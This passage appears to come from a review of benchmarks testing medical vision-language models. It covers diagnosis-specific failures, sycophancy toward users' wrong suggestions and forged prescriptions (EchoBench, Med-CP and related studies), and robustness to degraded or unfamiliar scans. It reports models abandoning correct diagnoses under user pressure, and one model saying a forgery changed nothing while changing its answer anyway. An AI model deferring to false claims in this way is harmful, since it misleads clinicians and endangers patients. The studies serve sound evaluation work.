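*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. It compared the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL 7B with two medical models built from it, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The questions covered seven findings, each with 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that didn't.

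The image-reliance score is how often the answer changed when each X-ray was swapped for one from a patient with the opposite label, minus how often it changed after a harmless edit, such as a two-degree rotation. A higher score is better.

| Model | Correct, all findings | Pneumothoraces found | Image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.8% | 0% | 7.5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 53.4% | 0% | 9.1 points |
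| Lingshu 7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 45.7 points |

Lingshu was right on 76.7% of all pneumothorax questions, so it wasn't just answering yes more often. The same starting model gained a great deal from one developer's medical training and almost nothing from another's. Kale and Bajwa conclude that medical training "neither reliably causes nor removes" the failure on pneumothorax.

They also tried four prompts: the standard one, a bare question, a request for a one-word answer, and an instruction to act as a clinician. Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax with all four, so it was perfectly steady and useless. HuatuoGPT-Vision found one of the 432 lung nodules with the standard prompt but 79% of them when it had to answer in one word. Its false alarms rose by about as much, so it had become more willing to say yes without getting better at recognising nodules. (Lingshu's results in the table are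 for the standard prompt, and they don't show whether it would hold up under the others.)

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) tested how often models make things up about medical images. LLaVA 1.5 beat LLaVA-Med on every type of image. Qwen3-VL 4B also beat MedGemma 4B on every type, but MedGemma was not built from Qwen3-VL, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

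Some evidence from text tasks points the other way. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested how well models handle numbers in clinical records. When the researchers changed the records from a fixed template to the style of ordinary notes, performance fell by 10% to 22% for general-purpose models and by 0.5% to 15% for medical models. Medical training might therefore make a model more robust to changes that its training data contained, such as the varied layout of real notes. The wordings that MedGemma and LLaVA-Med handled badly were simpler than anything in their medical training.

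## Wrong suggestions from the user: EchoBench and Med-CP

Suppose a junior doctor uploads a chest X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung, asks what it shows, and adds that the lungs look clear. A sycophantic model agrees, although it would have reported the collapse without that remark. The doctor is making an ordinary comment rather than attacking the model, but a model that defers to such comments can't give a useful second opinion.

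Two benchmarks give opposite results on whether medical training makes models more vulnerable to a user's wrong suggestions. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-Med accepted nearly every wrong suggestion, far more than the general-purpose LLaVA did. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) found that MedGemma lost less accuracy than Gemma 3 on a test called Med-CP. The models' training explains part of the conflict, and the way each test applies pressure probably explains much of the rest.

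### How EchoBench works

EchoBench has 2,122 medical images from 18 clinical departments, each with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. Each question has one correct option and one to four wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues asked 24 models each question twice, first neutrally and then with a remark favouring a wrong option.

EchoBench uses 90 such prompts, ten for each of nine kinds of bias. Patients cite a website, a hospital in a more developed region or a relative's diagnosis. Physicians rely on their long experience, a similar recent case or the supposed agreement of their colleagues, and students rely on a textbook, a professor or a case they have memorised.

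The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the wrong answer that the user suggested:

$$\text{Sycophancy rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(A_i = U_i)$$

N is the number of questions, A<sub>i</sub> the model's answer to question i, and U<sub>i</sub> the user's wrong suggestion. The function I equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The table gives percentages for ten of the models, averaged over the nine biases. The last column shows how often the model's answer differed from its neutral answer.

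| Model | Kind | Clean accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | medical | 32.75 | 98.75 | 70.71 |
| Qilin-Med-VL | medical | 29.78 | 97.71 | 68.62 |
| RadFM | medical | 23.81 | 77.15 | 58.08 |
| MedDr | medical | 52.45 | 58.48 | 58.32 |
| Grok-2-Vision | general | 54.90 | 89.95 | 74.97 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | general | 55.47 | 81.72 | 67.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | general | 66.31 | 59.15 | 50.61 |
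| LLaVA-1.5 7B | general | 43.45 | 55.39 | 42.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general | 56.69 | 45.98 | 37.24 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | general | 48.12 | 38.51 | 26.08 |

Two of the four medical models agreed with almost every wrong suggestion, but MedDr resisted them about as well as GPT-4.1. Yuan and colleagues attribute MedDr's result to its training on high-quality medical image classification data. DeepSeek-VL, a small general-purpose model, was the most resistant of the 24 models.

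### Agreement that the user didn't cause

The sycophancy rate penalises inaccurate models even when the user has no influence on them. A model that picks at random will match the user's wrong suggestion 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. A model that ignored the user and always read the scans correctly would score 0%.

The last column of the table shows how much this matters. LLaVA-Med agreed with the user on 98.75% of questions but changed its answer on only 70.71%, so on at least 28% it had already picked the wrong option that the user then suggested. For LLaVA-1.5, the minimum is about 13%. Counting changed answers instead of agreement narrows the gap between the two models from 43 percentage points to 28. It also puts Grok-2-Vision, a commercial general-purpose model, slightly above LLaVA-Med.

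When the user suggested a wrong answer, LLaVA-Med answered at most 1.25% of questions correctly, so its accuracy fell by at least 31.5 points from 32.75%. GPT-4.1 answered at most 40.85% correctly, a drop of at least 25 points. The two drops could be fairly close in percentage points, but LLaVA-Med lost nearly all of its correct answers, while GPT-4.1 may have lost well under half.

The choice of prompts also raises the rates. Yuan and colleagues tested candidate prompts on models first and kept the ones that produced agreement, so a typical remark from a patient or doctor would probably mislead models less often.

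Even with these corrections, LLaVA-Med did very badly. GPT-4.1's agreement with users ranged from 27% in neurosurgery to 93% in haematology, and models generally agreed less in departments where they were more accurate. LLaVA-Med agreed with almost everything in both departments, so its medical knowledge seems to have made little difference. Its results resemble those of DeepSeek-V3, which had a clean accuracy of 28.89% and a sycophancy rate of 95.17%. DeepSeek released that model as text-only, and a model that can't see the scan has little basis for contradicting the user.

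Yuan and colleagues blame the failure of LLaVA-Med and Qilin-Med-VL to follow instructions, which they say led to irrelevant answers. But irrelevant answers alone would not match the user's choice 98.75% of the time. LLaVA-Med may often have repeated part of the prompt instead of giving a single letter. GPT-4o, which extracted answers from badly formatted replies, may then have read the user's option as LLaVA-Med's answer.

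Adding an instruction to check every claim against the image helped the stronger models. It cut GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate from 59.15% to 35.42% and MedDr's from 58.48% to 52.68%. LLaVA-Med's rate fell by only one percentage point, to 97.79%, and LLaVA-1.5's barely changed.

### Med-CP and the Gemma pairs

Xue and colleagues built Med-CP from 89,727 multiple-choice questions in 43 public datasets, and compared models on a smaller set of 407. The user states a degree of confidence, names an answer and may add supporting evidence, which HuatuoGPT-Vision wrote for each wrong option. The score is ordinary accuracy, so agreeing with the user can't lower it on questions the model already got wrong. Figures below are percentages, except accuracy drops, which are in percentage points.

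| Model | Kind | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Accuracy drop | Accuracy drop with evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | general | 77.64 | 49.14 | 28.50 | 28.75 |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 83.07 | 64.26 | 18.81 | 18.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 81.08 | 58.96 | 22.12 | 21.87 |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 82.30 | 70.02 | 12.28 | 13.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | general | 81.08 | 51.35 | 29.73 | 43.98 |
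| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | medical | 86.24 | 50.36 | 35.88 | 44.48 |
| GPT-4o | general | 82.55 | 71.01 | 11.54 | 18.33 |
| Gemini | general | 87.68 | 56.75 | 30.93 | 29.43 |

MedGemma's drop was about ten points smaller than Gemma 3's at both sizes, which is more than chance would usually produce with 407 questions. The larger pair is more informative because the two models were almost equally accurate on neutral questions, yet MedGemma 27B kept more of its correct answers.

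Size also seems to have helped. The 27B version of each model lost about six points less than the 4B version, although Xue and colleagues conclude that scaling up brought no clear gain in robustness. (In the Qwen2.5-VL family it brought almost none.)

Medical accuracy doesn't ensure that a model resists wrong suggestions. HuatuoGPT-Vision beat both MedGemma models on neutral questions but lost 35.88 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and more when the user added evidence that HuatuoGPT-Vision itself had written. Its drop was larger than Qwen2.5-VL 7B's. One version of HuatuoGPT-Vision was built from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but Xue and colleagues may have used an older version, so this may not be a comparison between a medical model and its own base model.

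The commercial models also differed widely, with GPT-4o losing 11.54 points and Gemini 30.93. Adding evidence lowered GPT-4o's score by another seven points but made almost no difference to the Gemma and MedGemma models.

The 4B MedGemma model also failed completely at grading the severity of lesions, falling from 47% to 0%, which its average doesn't show. It dropped less on easier tasks, such as naming the type of scan. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its overall accuracy under wrong suggestions from 64.26% to 58.23%. Xue and colleagues still found the Gemma results promising enough to try corrective fine-tuning on MedGemma.

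### Why the two benchmarks disagree

One reason is that medical training is done in different ways, with different effects on the model. Google mixed medical data into a repeat of Gemma 3's final training stages, which probably preserved more of the ability to follow instructions than LLaVA-Med's separate fine-tuning did.

The LLaVA comparison is also loose, because LLaVA-Med 1.5 uses the language model Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna-7B. Some of the difference between them may come from the language models rather than from medical training.

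*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) appears to support EchoBench. It measured how often 16 models abandoned correct answers under pressure, such as a rebuke from a senior expert or a claim that other doctors disagreed. The average was 70.5% for the medical models, 53.3% for open general-purpose models and 43.6% for commercial ones. Xu and colleagues call this a "specialization paradox" and conclude that medical fine-tuning makes models more sycophantic.

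The groups behind these averages differ in age and general training, and the commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Doubao-Vision) are probably much larger than models such as LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B. Only two of the four medical models had a close general-purpose counterpart in the study. MedGemma 4B changed 67.8% of its correct answers and Gemma 3 4B changed 63.0%, while LLaVA-Med changed 64.4% and LLaVA 7B changed 67.6%. On average, the two medical models were less than one point worse than their counterparts. Nearly all of the 27-point gap between the medical and commercial groups must therefore come from something other than medical specialisation.

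Xu and colleagues also kept only the questions on which pressure had changed a model's correct answer in earlier trials, which raises the rates for every model. Some of the wrong options make no sense. One question, about how many infarcts an image shows, has the options "hematologic", "2", "four" and "yes". MedDr had the lowest sycophancy rate of the medical models in EchoBench but the highest average of all 16 models in this study, at 75.1%, so a model's rank on one of these tests is a poor guide to its rank on another.

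Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, provide more direct evidence about instructions. They took a model's own explanation of an answer about a radiology image, had GPT-4o-mini alter one clinical detail, and gave the altered text back to the model as evidence. LLaVA-Med changed 38.0% of its answers and MedGemma 46.9%. When the prompt also told the models to trust the evidence, MedGemma's figure rose to 55.9%, but LLaVA-Med's stayed about the same, at 36.3%. MedGemma was also slightly more likely to change its answer when the text came from "a senior radiologist" than from "a medical student", while LLaVA-Med showed no reliable difference.

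The ability to follow instructions can therefore help or harm a model. A model needs it to obey a request to check the scan, but will also obey a request to trust a false report. A model that follows instructions poorly may appear independent in one test and copy the user's answer in another.

### Is there a trade-off with invented findings?

A model that invents findings is dangerous even without pressure from the user. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested whether models that invent fewer findings are also more sycophantic. They asked three general-purpose and three medical models 1,151 questions from three public collections. Whenever a model answered correctly, they told it in separate conversations that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or the latest guidelines supported a particular wrong answer.

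They estimated the tendency to invent findings by blurring each image slightly and then heavily, and combining the model's raw scores for its possible next words:

$$\text{Hallucination score} = H(\text{softmax}(1.5\,\ell_{light} - 0.5\,\ell_{heavy}))$$

The two ℓ terms are the scores under light and heavy blur, and the subtraction reduces the weight of anything the model would say without a readable image. Softmax turns the result into probabilities, and H is their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. The score therefore measures uncertainty rather than counting invented findings, so a model that confidently described a nonexistent tumour could still score well.

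Aranya and Desai's measure of sycophancy weights each abandoned answer by the model's confidence in it, because giving up a confident diagnosis seems worse than giving up a guess. The table shows the results for VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions also used in the ProbMed study. Confidence ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Kind | Hallucination score | Correct answers kept | Confidence | Weighted sycophancy |
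|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | general | 0.309 | 0% | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| MedGemma | medical | 0.492 | 2.7% | 0.943 | 0.918 |
| LLaVA-Med | medical | 0.626 | 13.9% | 0.786 | 0.675 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical | 0.663 | 5.0% | 0.602 | 0.575 |
| IDEFICS2 8B | general | 0.711 | 30.3% | 0.833 | 0.554 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | general | 0.944 | 0.6% | 0.755 | 0.751 |

Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, lower hallucination scores went with higher weighted sycophancy (a correlation of −0.53). But the same six models each appear three times. When Aranya and Desai averaged the results for each model, the correlation was −0.49 and no longer statistically significant.

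Part of the correlation may also come from how the measures are defined. A confident model tends to have low entropy, which lowers its hallucination score, and its confidence gives each abandoned answer more weight in its sycophancy score. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 both gave up almost every correct answer, but their weighted sycophancy scores differ by 0.16 because Qwen3-VL was more confident.

The unweighted figures show a much weaker pattern. On VQA-RAD, the rank correlation between the hallucination score and the share of correct answers kept is only about 0.37. LLaVA-1.5 had the worst hallucination score and kept almost none of its correct answers. A trade-off may exist, but six models aren't enough to establish it.

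The study does reverse EchoBench's ranking of the LLaVA models. LLaVA-Med kept 13.9% of its correct answers on VQA-RAD and LLaVA-1.5 kept 0.6%, with similar gaps on the other two collections. In EchoBench the suggestion was part of the question, but here the model had already given an answer. If LLaVA-Med tends to repeat text already in the conversation, it might copy the user's option in EchoBench and its own earlier answer here, though neither study tested this.

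By contrast, MedGemma kept most of its accuracy in Med-CP, where the user offered an opinion along with the question, but abandoned about 97% of its correct answers when someone objected afterwards. A hospital that tested only the first situation would greatly underestimate how often the model abandons correct answers in the second.

### Fabricated evidence

Users can also support a wrong suggestion with a document. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma 4B and three general-purpose Qwen models on 400 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. After a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed up to ten times, either with words alone or with a fake prescription whose diagnosis field contained the wrong answer. The scan stayed in the conversation throughout. With three scripts and two versions of the system prompt, this produced 19,200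 conversations.

In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL 7B correctly said that a CT scan showed both kidneys. The user attached a prescription reading "No". The model said that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, but in the same reply it changed its answer to no.

When the system prompt didn't say that the documents were fake, the models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. Qwen3-VL 8B abandoned 54.1% and MedGemma 99.6%. A model that guessed afresh after each of the ten objections would almost certainly change a yes/no answer at some point, but 99.7% of all the reversals came within the first three objections.

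The fake prescription had opposite effects on two of the general-purpose models. When the user insisted but claimed no authority, it raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL 7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. When the user cited specialists, it lowered Qwen3-VL's share from 77.7% to 50.9%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the document made Qwen3-VL re-examine the image. In support of this, the model still switched to the correct answer 70% of the time when the user backed its mistake with a prescription.

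MedGemma abandoned so many answers without the forged prescription that adding it could hardly increase the number. It rejected the forgery while still holding the correct answer in only nine conversations, and later abandoned that answer in all nine. Qwen2.5-VL 7B rejected the forgery while still holding the correct answer in 385 conversations, and later abandoned that answer in 77% of them. Rejecting the forgery is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep its diagnosis.

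The experiment did not include Gemma 3, so it can't show whether medical training caused MedGemma's collapse. MedGemma's training data included VQA-RAD, which should, if anything, have made the questions easier for it. The prescription was crude, with placeholder names and a one-word diagnosis, and models might reject a realistic forgery less often. Qwen3-VL's resistance is hard to reconcile with Aranya and Desai's finding that the model kept none of its correct answers on questions from the same collection. The two experiments used different wording for the objections and different methods of deciding whether an answer had changed, so neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

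Genuine medical records can mislead models too. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) paired chest X-rays with misleading reports, notes or earlier images. Depending on the source, misleading text changed 45.6% to 78.1% of answers on average, and misleading visual material changed 35.7% to 61.7%. When text changed an answer, the new answer matched the misleading label 74.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for visual material. Misleading text seems to steer models towards a particular answer, while misleading images more often just make their answers less stable. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested both general-purpose and medical models on chest X-rays and found that text generally outweighed the image and that even irrelevant reports had a strong influence.

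### Do newer models resist better?

The best recent evidence on a matched pair comes from written cases without images. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases in conversation with a simulated patient. After the first diagnosis, the patient insisted three times on a different condition without adding any medical information. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis changed when the patient proposed a plausible wrong condition, and how often the model adopted a made-up disease. It also shows how much accuracy fell with the plausible condition on cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

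| Model | Kind | Diagnosis changed | Made-up disease adopted | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 points |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | general | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 points |

Medical training nearly halved Gemma's accuracy drop, much as it did for the same pair of models in Med-CP. When the patient named another condition, Gemma 3 abandoned 66.0% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence, compared with 31.4% for MedGemma.

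But the newer general-purpose models did better still, including some that aren't commercial. Qwen3.5 9B, which is a third of MedGemma's size and has no specialised medical training, changed its diagnosis in 39.9% of the conversations about a plausible condition and lost 11.3 points of accuracy. If a hospital were choosing among these models for written consultations, MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 would matter less than the fact that both are older models.

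A newer medical model isn't necessarily more resistant to wrong suggestions. MedGemma is more recent than LLaVA-Med and usually more accurate, but it gave up slightly more correct answers in Xu and colleagues' test and many more in Aranya and Desai's. None of the studies with separate figures for MedGemma lists version 1.5 or MedGemma 2 among its tested models, so it is unclear whether Google's later training has changed this.

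## Degraded scans and unfamiliar image types

A model can also fail when a patient moves during an MRI scan, or when a hospital uses a type of image that the model's developers left out of its training data. In one test, MedGemma was far steadier than Gemini 2.5 Flash on faulty images, but in a much larger one, medical and general-purpose models lost about the same amount of accuracy. On unfamiliar types of image, medical training often gives no advantage.

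### Image faults and how testers set their severity

Each kind of scan has its own faults. Movement blurs an image or leaves faint copies of the anatomy on an MRI scan. Low radiation doses make CT scans grainy, and metal implants cause streaks. An uneven magnetic field makes one side of an MRI scan brighter than the other. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different shades, so two slides of the same tumour can differ in colour.

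Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, imitated 40 faults across eight types of image. Twelve of them, such as blur, noise and rotation, can affect any picture, and the other 28 are specific to medical images. The researchers set severity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the original image x with the altered image y:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

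Here μ is the average brightness of a small patch, σ² is how much the brightness varies within it, and σ<sub>xy</sub> is how closely the brightness of matching patches in the two images varies together. The constants c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. For each fault, a program adjusted its strength until the score fell into one of five ranges, from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the most severe.

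Two faults can have the same similarity score but matter very differently to a radiologist. Rotating a scan lowers the score a lot but hides nothing, while a small smudge over a lung nodule hardly changes the score but hides the nodule.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had three radiologists set the severity instead. At the mild level the signs of disease remain intact, and at the severe level a diagnosis is difficult but still possible. The radiologists also reviewed the altered images with their questions and removed about 8.3%, either because the fault had destroyed the evidence or because the question gave away the answer. This is a better basis for a robustness test, since the correct answer should still be visible in every image.

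### Gemini's collapse in MedFM-Robust

Cui and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from OmniMedVQA, which Pramana and colleagues also used in their attack study. The table shows the three models they report in the most detail. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Kind | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop | Relative drop | Accuracy on faulty images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
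| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general | 67.0% | 36.1 points | 54% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | general | 50.0% | about 6 points | 12% | about 44% |
| MedGemma | medical | below 67.0% | 3.1 points | under 20% | below 63.9% |

Cui and colleagues give MedGemma's accuracy on clean images only in a chart, but some limits can be worked out from their text. Gemini had the highest clean accuracy, so MedGemma's accuracy on faulty images was at most 63.9%. The researchers also write that general-purpose models answered questions more accurately. If that includes GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma scored below 50% on clean images and below 47% on faulty ones. MedGemma was the steadiest of the three models, but not necessarily the most accurate on faulty images. It needed a clean accuracy of only about 34% to outscore Gemini on those images.

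Gemini's result looks suspicious. The 36.1 points appear to be an average over all five severity levels, including the mildest, at which the picture barely changes. In *MedQ-Deg*, which took some of its questions from the same collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than 3 points. Some of the faults in MedFM-Robust were probably more severe, but GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma were tested on the same faults and lost little.

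Gemini may have refused to answer, or answered in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. If the faults themselves lowered its score by 3 points, refusals and unreadable answers would have to make up about half of its replies to bring the score down to 30.9%. Cui and colleagues don't report refusals or explain how they extracted the answers, so this explanation is a guess.

They also report that motion blur and Gaussian blur lowered question-answering scores the most, by around 8 points each. That figure probably leaves Gemini out, because if Gemini lost 36.1 points on average, the average loss across all five models must be at least 10 points.

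The models seemed much steadier when they wrote captions. Cui and colleagues scored the captions from 0 to 1 with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption, and every model lost less than 0.02. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a caption that places fluid around the left lung shares most of its words with one that places it around the right. But MedGemma's accuracy at marking where something was in an image, a task for which the researchers had tuned it with LoRA, fell from 65.4% to 22.3%.

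### Forty models on the same faults

MedQ-Deg is a much larger comparison, with 24,894 question-and-answer pairs, 18 image faults, seven types of image and 40 models. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points for commercial models, 2.9 for open general-purpose models and 2.8 for medical models. MedQ-Deg also includes three pairs of related models. The clean accuracy in the table is the published accuracy on faulty images plus the published drop.

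| Model | Kind | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on faulty images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | general | 35.8% | 31.5% | 4.3 points |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 34.7% | 31.5% | 3.2 points |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 33.8% | 31.4% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | general | 31.3% | 29.9% | 1.4 points |
| Lingshu 32B | medical | 40.0% | 36.1% | 3.9 points |

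Both MedGemma models lost slightly less accuracy than their Gemma counterparts, but Lingshu lost more than Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. Lingshu was still more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL on faulty images. Qwen2.5-VL also had less accuracy to lose, because it scored 0% on treatment questions even with clean images. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score higher than that, so Qwen2.5-VL may not have given its answers in the expected form.

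Differences of a point or two mean little here. The averages give equal weight to six kinds of question, and the published percentages imply that two of the six have fewer than 60 questions each.

Changes in brightness and contrast lowered the models' scores by 2.0 points on average, while faults from the scanning process, such as streaks in a CT scan made from too few measurements, lowered them by 5.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models handle scanner faults badly because ordinary photographs don't contain them. But medical models lost 5.5 points to these faults, about the same as commercial models (5.4) and open general-purpose ones (5.3), although that explanation implies they should have an advantage. Their training data may consist mostly of good scans.

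### Disease detection with noise, movement and cropping

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested models on a simpler task, classifying images as normal or diseased. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 OCT scans, which use light to produce cross-sections of the retina. Half of each set showed disease. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the medical models were MedGemma and BiomedCLIP.

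The researchers added mild noise, movement, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation.

| Type of image | Average clean accuracy | Relative drop with mild faults |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | 3.3% |
| OCT | 60.2% | 9.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | 10.5% |

BiomedCLIP, a medical model, had the highest accuracy on undegraded brain MRI scans (77.0%) and chest X-rays (76.0%), ahead of much larger commercial models. MedGemma, the other medical model, called most images normal and scored poorly, so its accuracy had little room to fall when scans were degraded.

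BiomedCLIP's advantage on chest X-rays disappeared when Cheng and colleagues added mild noise. Its accuracy fell to 46.6%, no better than guessing. On brain MRI, it scored 80.1% with mild noise, slightly more than without it. A hospital that tested the model only on noisy MRI scans would be misled about how it handles noisy X-rays.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on retinal photographs with real faults. MedGemma had the largest relative drop in accuracy, at 41%, and it correctly recognised far fewer healthy eyes. This test is more realistic than adding artificial noise, but the good and bad photographs came from different patients, so some of the drop could reflect harder cases.

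Refusals complicate the comparison because the study counts them as wrong answers. On chest X-rays blurred by movement, GPT-4o found 80.9% of the diseased cases when it had to answer with a single category, but only 33.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers attribute such declines to more frequent refusals. GPT-4o became more accurate on brain MRI after the researchers made the brightness uneven, possibly because it refused less often.

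When MedGemma reasoned step by step about chest X-rays, its conclusion contradicted its reasoning in 20.4% of cases, and mild movement raised this to 42.7%. A doctor who read only the explanation would often expect the opposite diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues saw no such contradictions in the other models and suggest that MedGemma's small size may be responsible.

### When a steady score comes from a constant answer

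Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested three medical versions of CLIP: MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP. They applied seven faults at five levels of severity to blood cells, breast scans, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and OCT scans, using two collections for each type. For each fault, they divided a model's errors by those of the ordinary, general-purpose CLIP:

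$$\text{Corruption error} = 100 \times \frac{\text{sum of the model's error rates over the five levels}}{\text{sum of CLIP's error rates over the five levels}}$$

A score below 100 means a model made fewer errors than CLIP. The medical models' scores, averaged over the faults, were below 100 in 15 of the 30 comparisons.

The scores measure robustness even less well than that result suggests. UniMedCLIP had the best score, 64.7, on one set of breast scans, but its accuracy was 73.08% both on the clean images and under every fault. That equals 114 of the 156 images, and the model almost certainly gave the same answer for all 156.

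On one set of retinal photographs with only two possible answers, BiomedCLIP probably gave one answer almost every time and UniMedCLIP the other. Under nearly every fault, BiomedCLIP's accuracy was about 20.94% and UniMedCLIP's was close to 79.06%, which add up to 100%. BiomedCLIP's overall score was much worse (372.3 against 100.3, where lower is better), probably because UniMedCLIP happened to favour the more common answer.

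Imam and colleagues also tuned BiomedCLIP with LoRA on a tenth of the clean training images. On one set of blood cell images, this raised its accuracy on clean images from 8.6% to 80.1%. Image faults cut the tuned model's accuracy by 37 points, to 42.7%, and the original's by less than one point, but the tuned model was still about five times as accurate on the faulty images. Comparing only the accuracy drops would favour the original, even though it did worse than guessing among the eight cell types.

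### Image types that the training didn't cover

A clear image can be as difficult as a degraded one if the model has never seen its type. In ProbMed, for example, CheXagent did badly on scans other than chest X-rays. Zhong and colleagues studied this problem more broadly by comparing CLIP with its medical versions on six sets of images.

They scored diagnosis by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of sick patients found against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, as the threshold for calling an image diseased changes. The area also has a simpler meaning:

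$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{sick} > s_{healthy})$$

Here s is the score the model gives an image. An AUC of 72.5% means that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 72.5% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that gives every image the same score gets an AUC of 50%, the same as guessing, however common the disease is. AUC therefore avoids the problem in the breast scan results, but it doesn't show whether the model's threshold for a positive answer would suit a clinic.

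The table gives AUC in percent, before any tuning and after light LoRA tuning on the same type of image.

| Images | CLIP, untuned | BiomedCLIP, untuned | CLIP, tuned | BiomedCLIP, tuned | MedCLIP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 54.05 | 72.50 | 85.72 | 84.60 | 90.44 |
| Lymph-node slides (Camelyon17) | 52.96 | 75.87 | 99.86 | 99.01 | 97.63 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | 72.05 | 67.26 | 89.24 | 88.61 | 86.39 |
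| Eye (GF3300) | 70.64 | 56.65 | 84.22 | 81.48 | 82.28 |
| Eye (PAPILA) | 78.25 | 78.33 | 95.74 | 92.91 | 81.80 |
| Eye (FairVLMed) | 60.19 | 54.33 | 74.63 | 73.61 | 73.69 |

Before tuning, BiomedCLIP did much better than CLIP on chest X-rays and lymph-node slides. It did worse on skin images and two of the three eye datasets, and matched CLIP on the third. Broad biomedical training therefore helped with some types of image but not others.

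After tuning, CLIP outperformed BiomedCLIP on all six sets, but by less than 3 points each time. MedCLIP, which was trained on radiology images, led on chest X-rays but trailed CLIP on everything else, so the benefit of its specialised training didn't extend to other types of image.

Before tuning, MedCLIP scored 48.27% on chest X-rays, slightly worse than guessing. When Zhong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder, the score rose to 89.77%. The encoder must already have captured most of the relevant information, but matching the images to written disease names did not make use of it. A low score on an unfamiliar task can likewise result from how the tester poses the task.

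Tuning trained every model on the type of image it was then tested on, so the tuned results measure how well the models adapt, not how well they perform on a type they have never seen. The untuned columns are more relevant to a hospital that installs a model without tuning it, and they give no general reason to prefer the medical model.

The LLaVA results are more favourable to medical training. LLaVA-Med hadn't trained on the type of eye image in FairVLMed, but it answered 64.73% of the yes/no questions about them correctly, against 45.44% for LLaVA. After the most extensive tuning, the gap shrank to 0.4 percentage points (84.57% against 84.17%). On SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, LLaVA was ahead before tuning (63.94% against 57.69%) even though LLaVA-Med had trained on radiology images, so familiarity with an image type evidently isn't the only factor that affects accuracy.

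### Answers about unreadable scans

A robust model should stop answering once a fault in the image has destroyed the evidence. Cheng and colleagues also made severely damaged versions of their images, and on average the models flagged poor quality in only 19.4% of the MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. These averages probably make the models look slightly worse than they are, because they include strongly rotated images, which a person could turn back.

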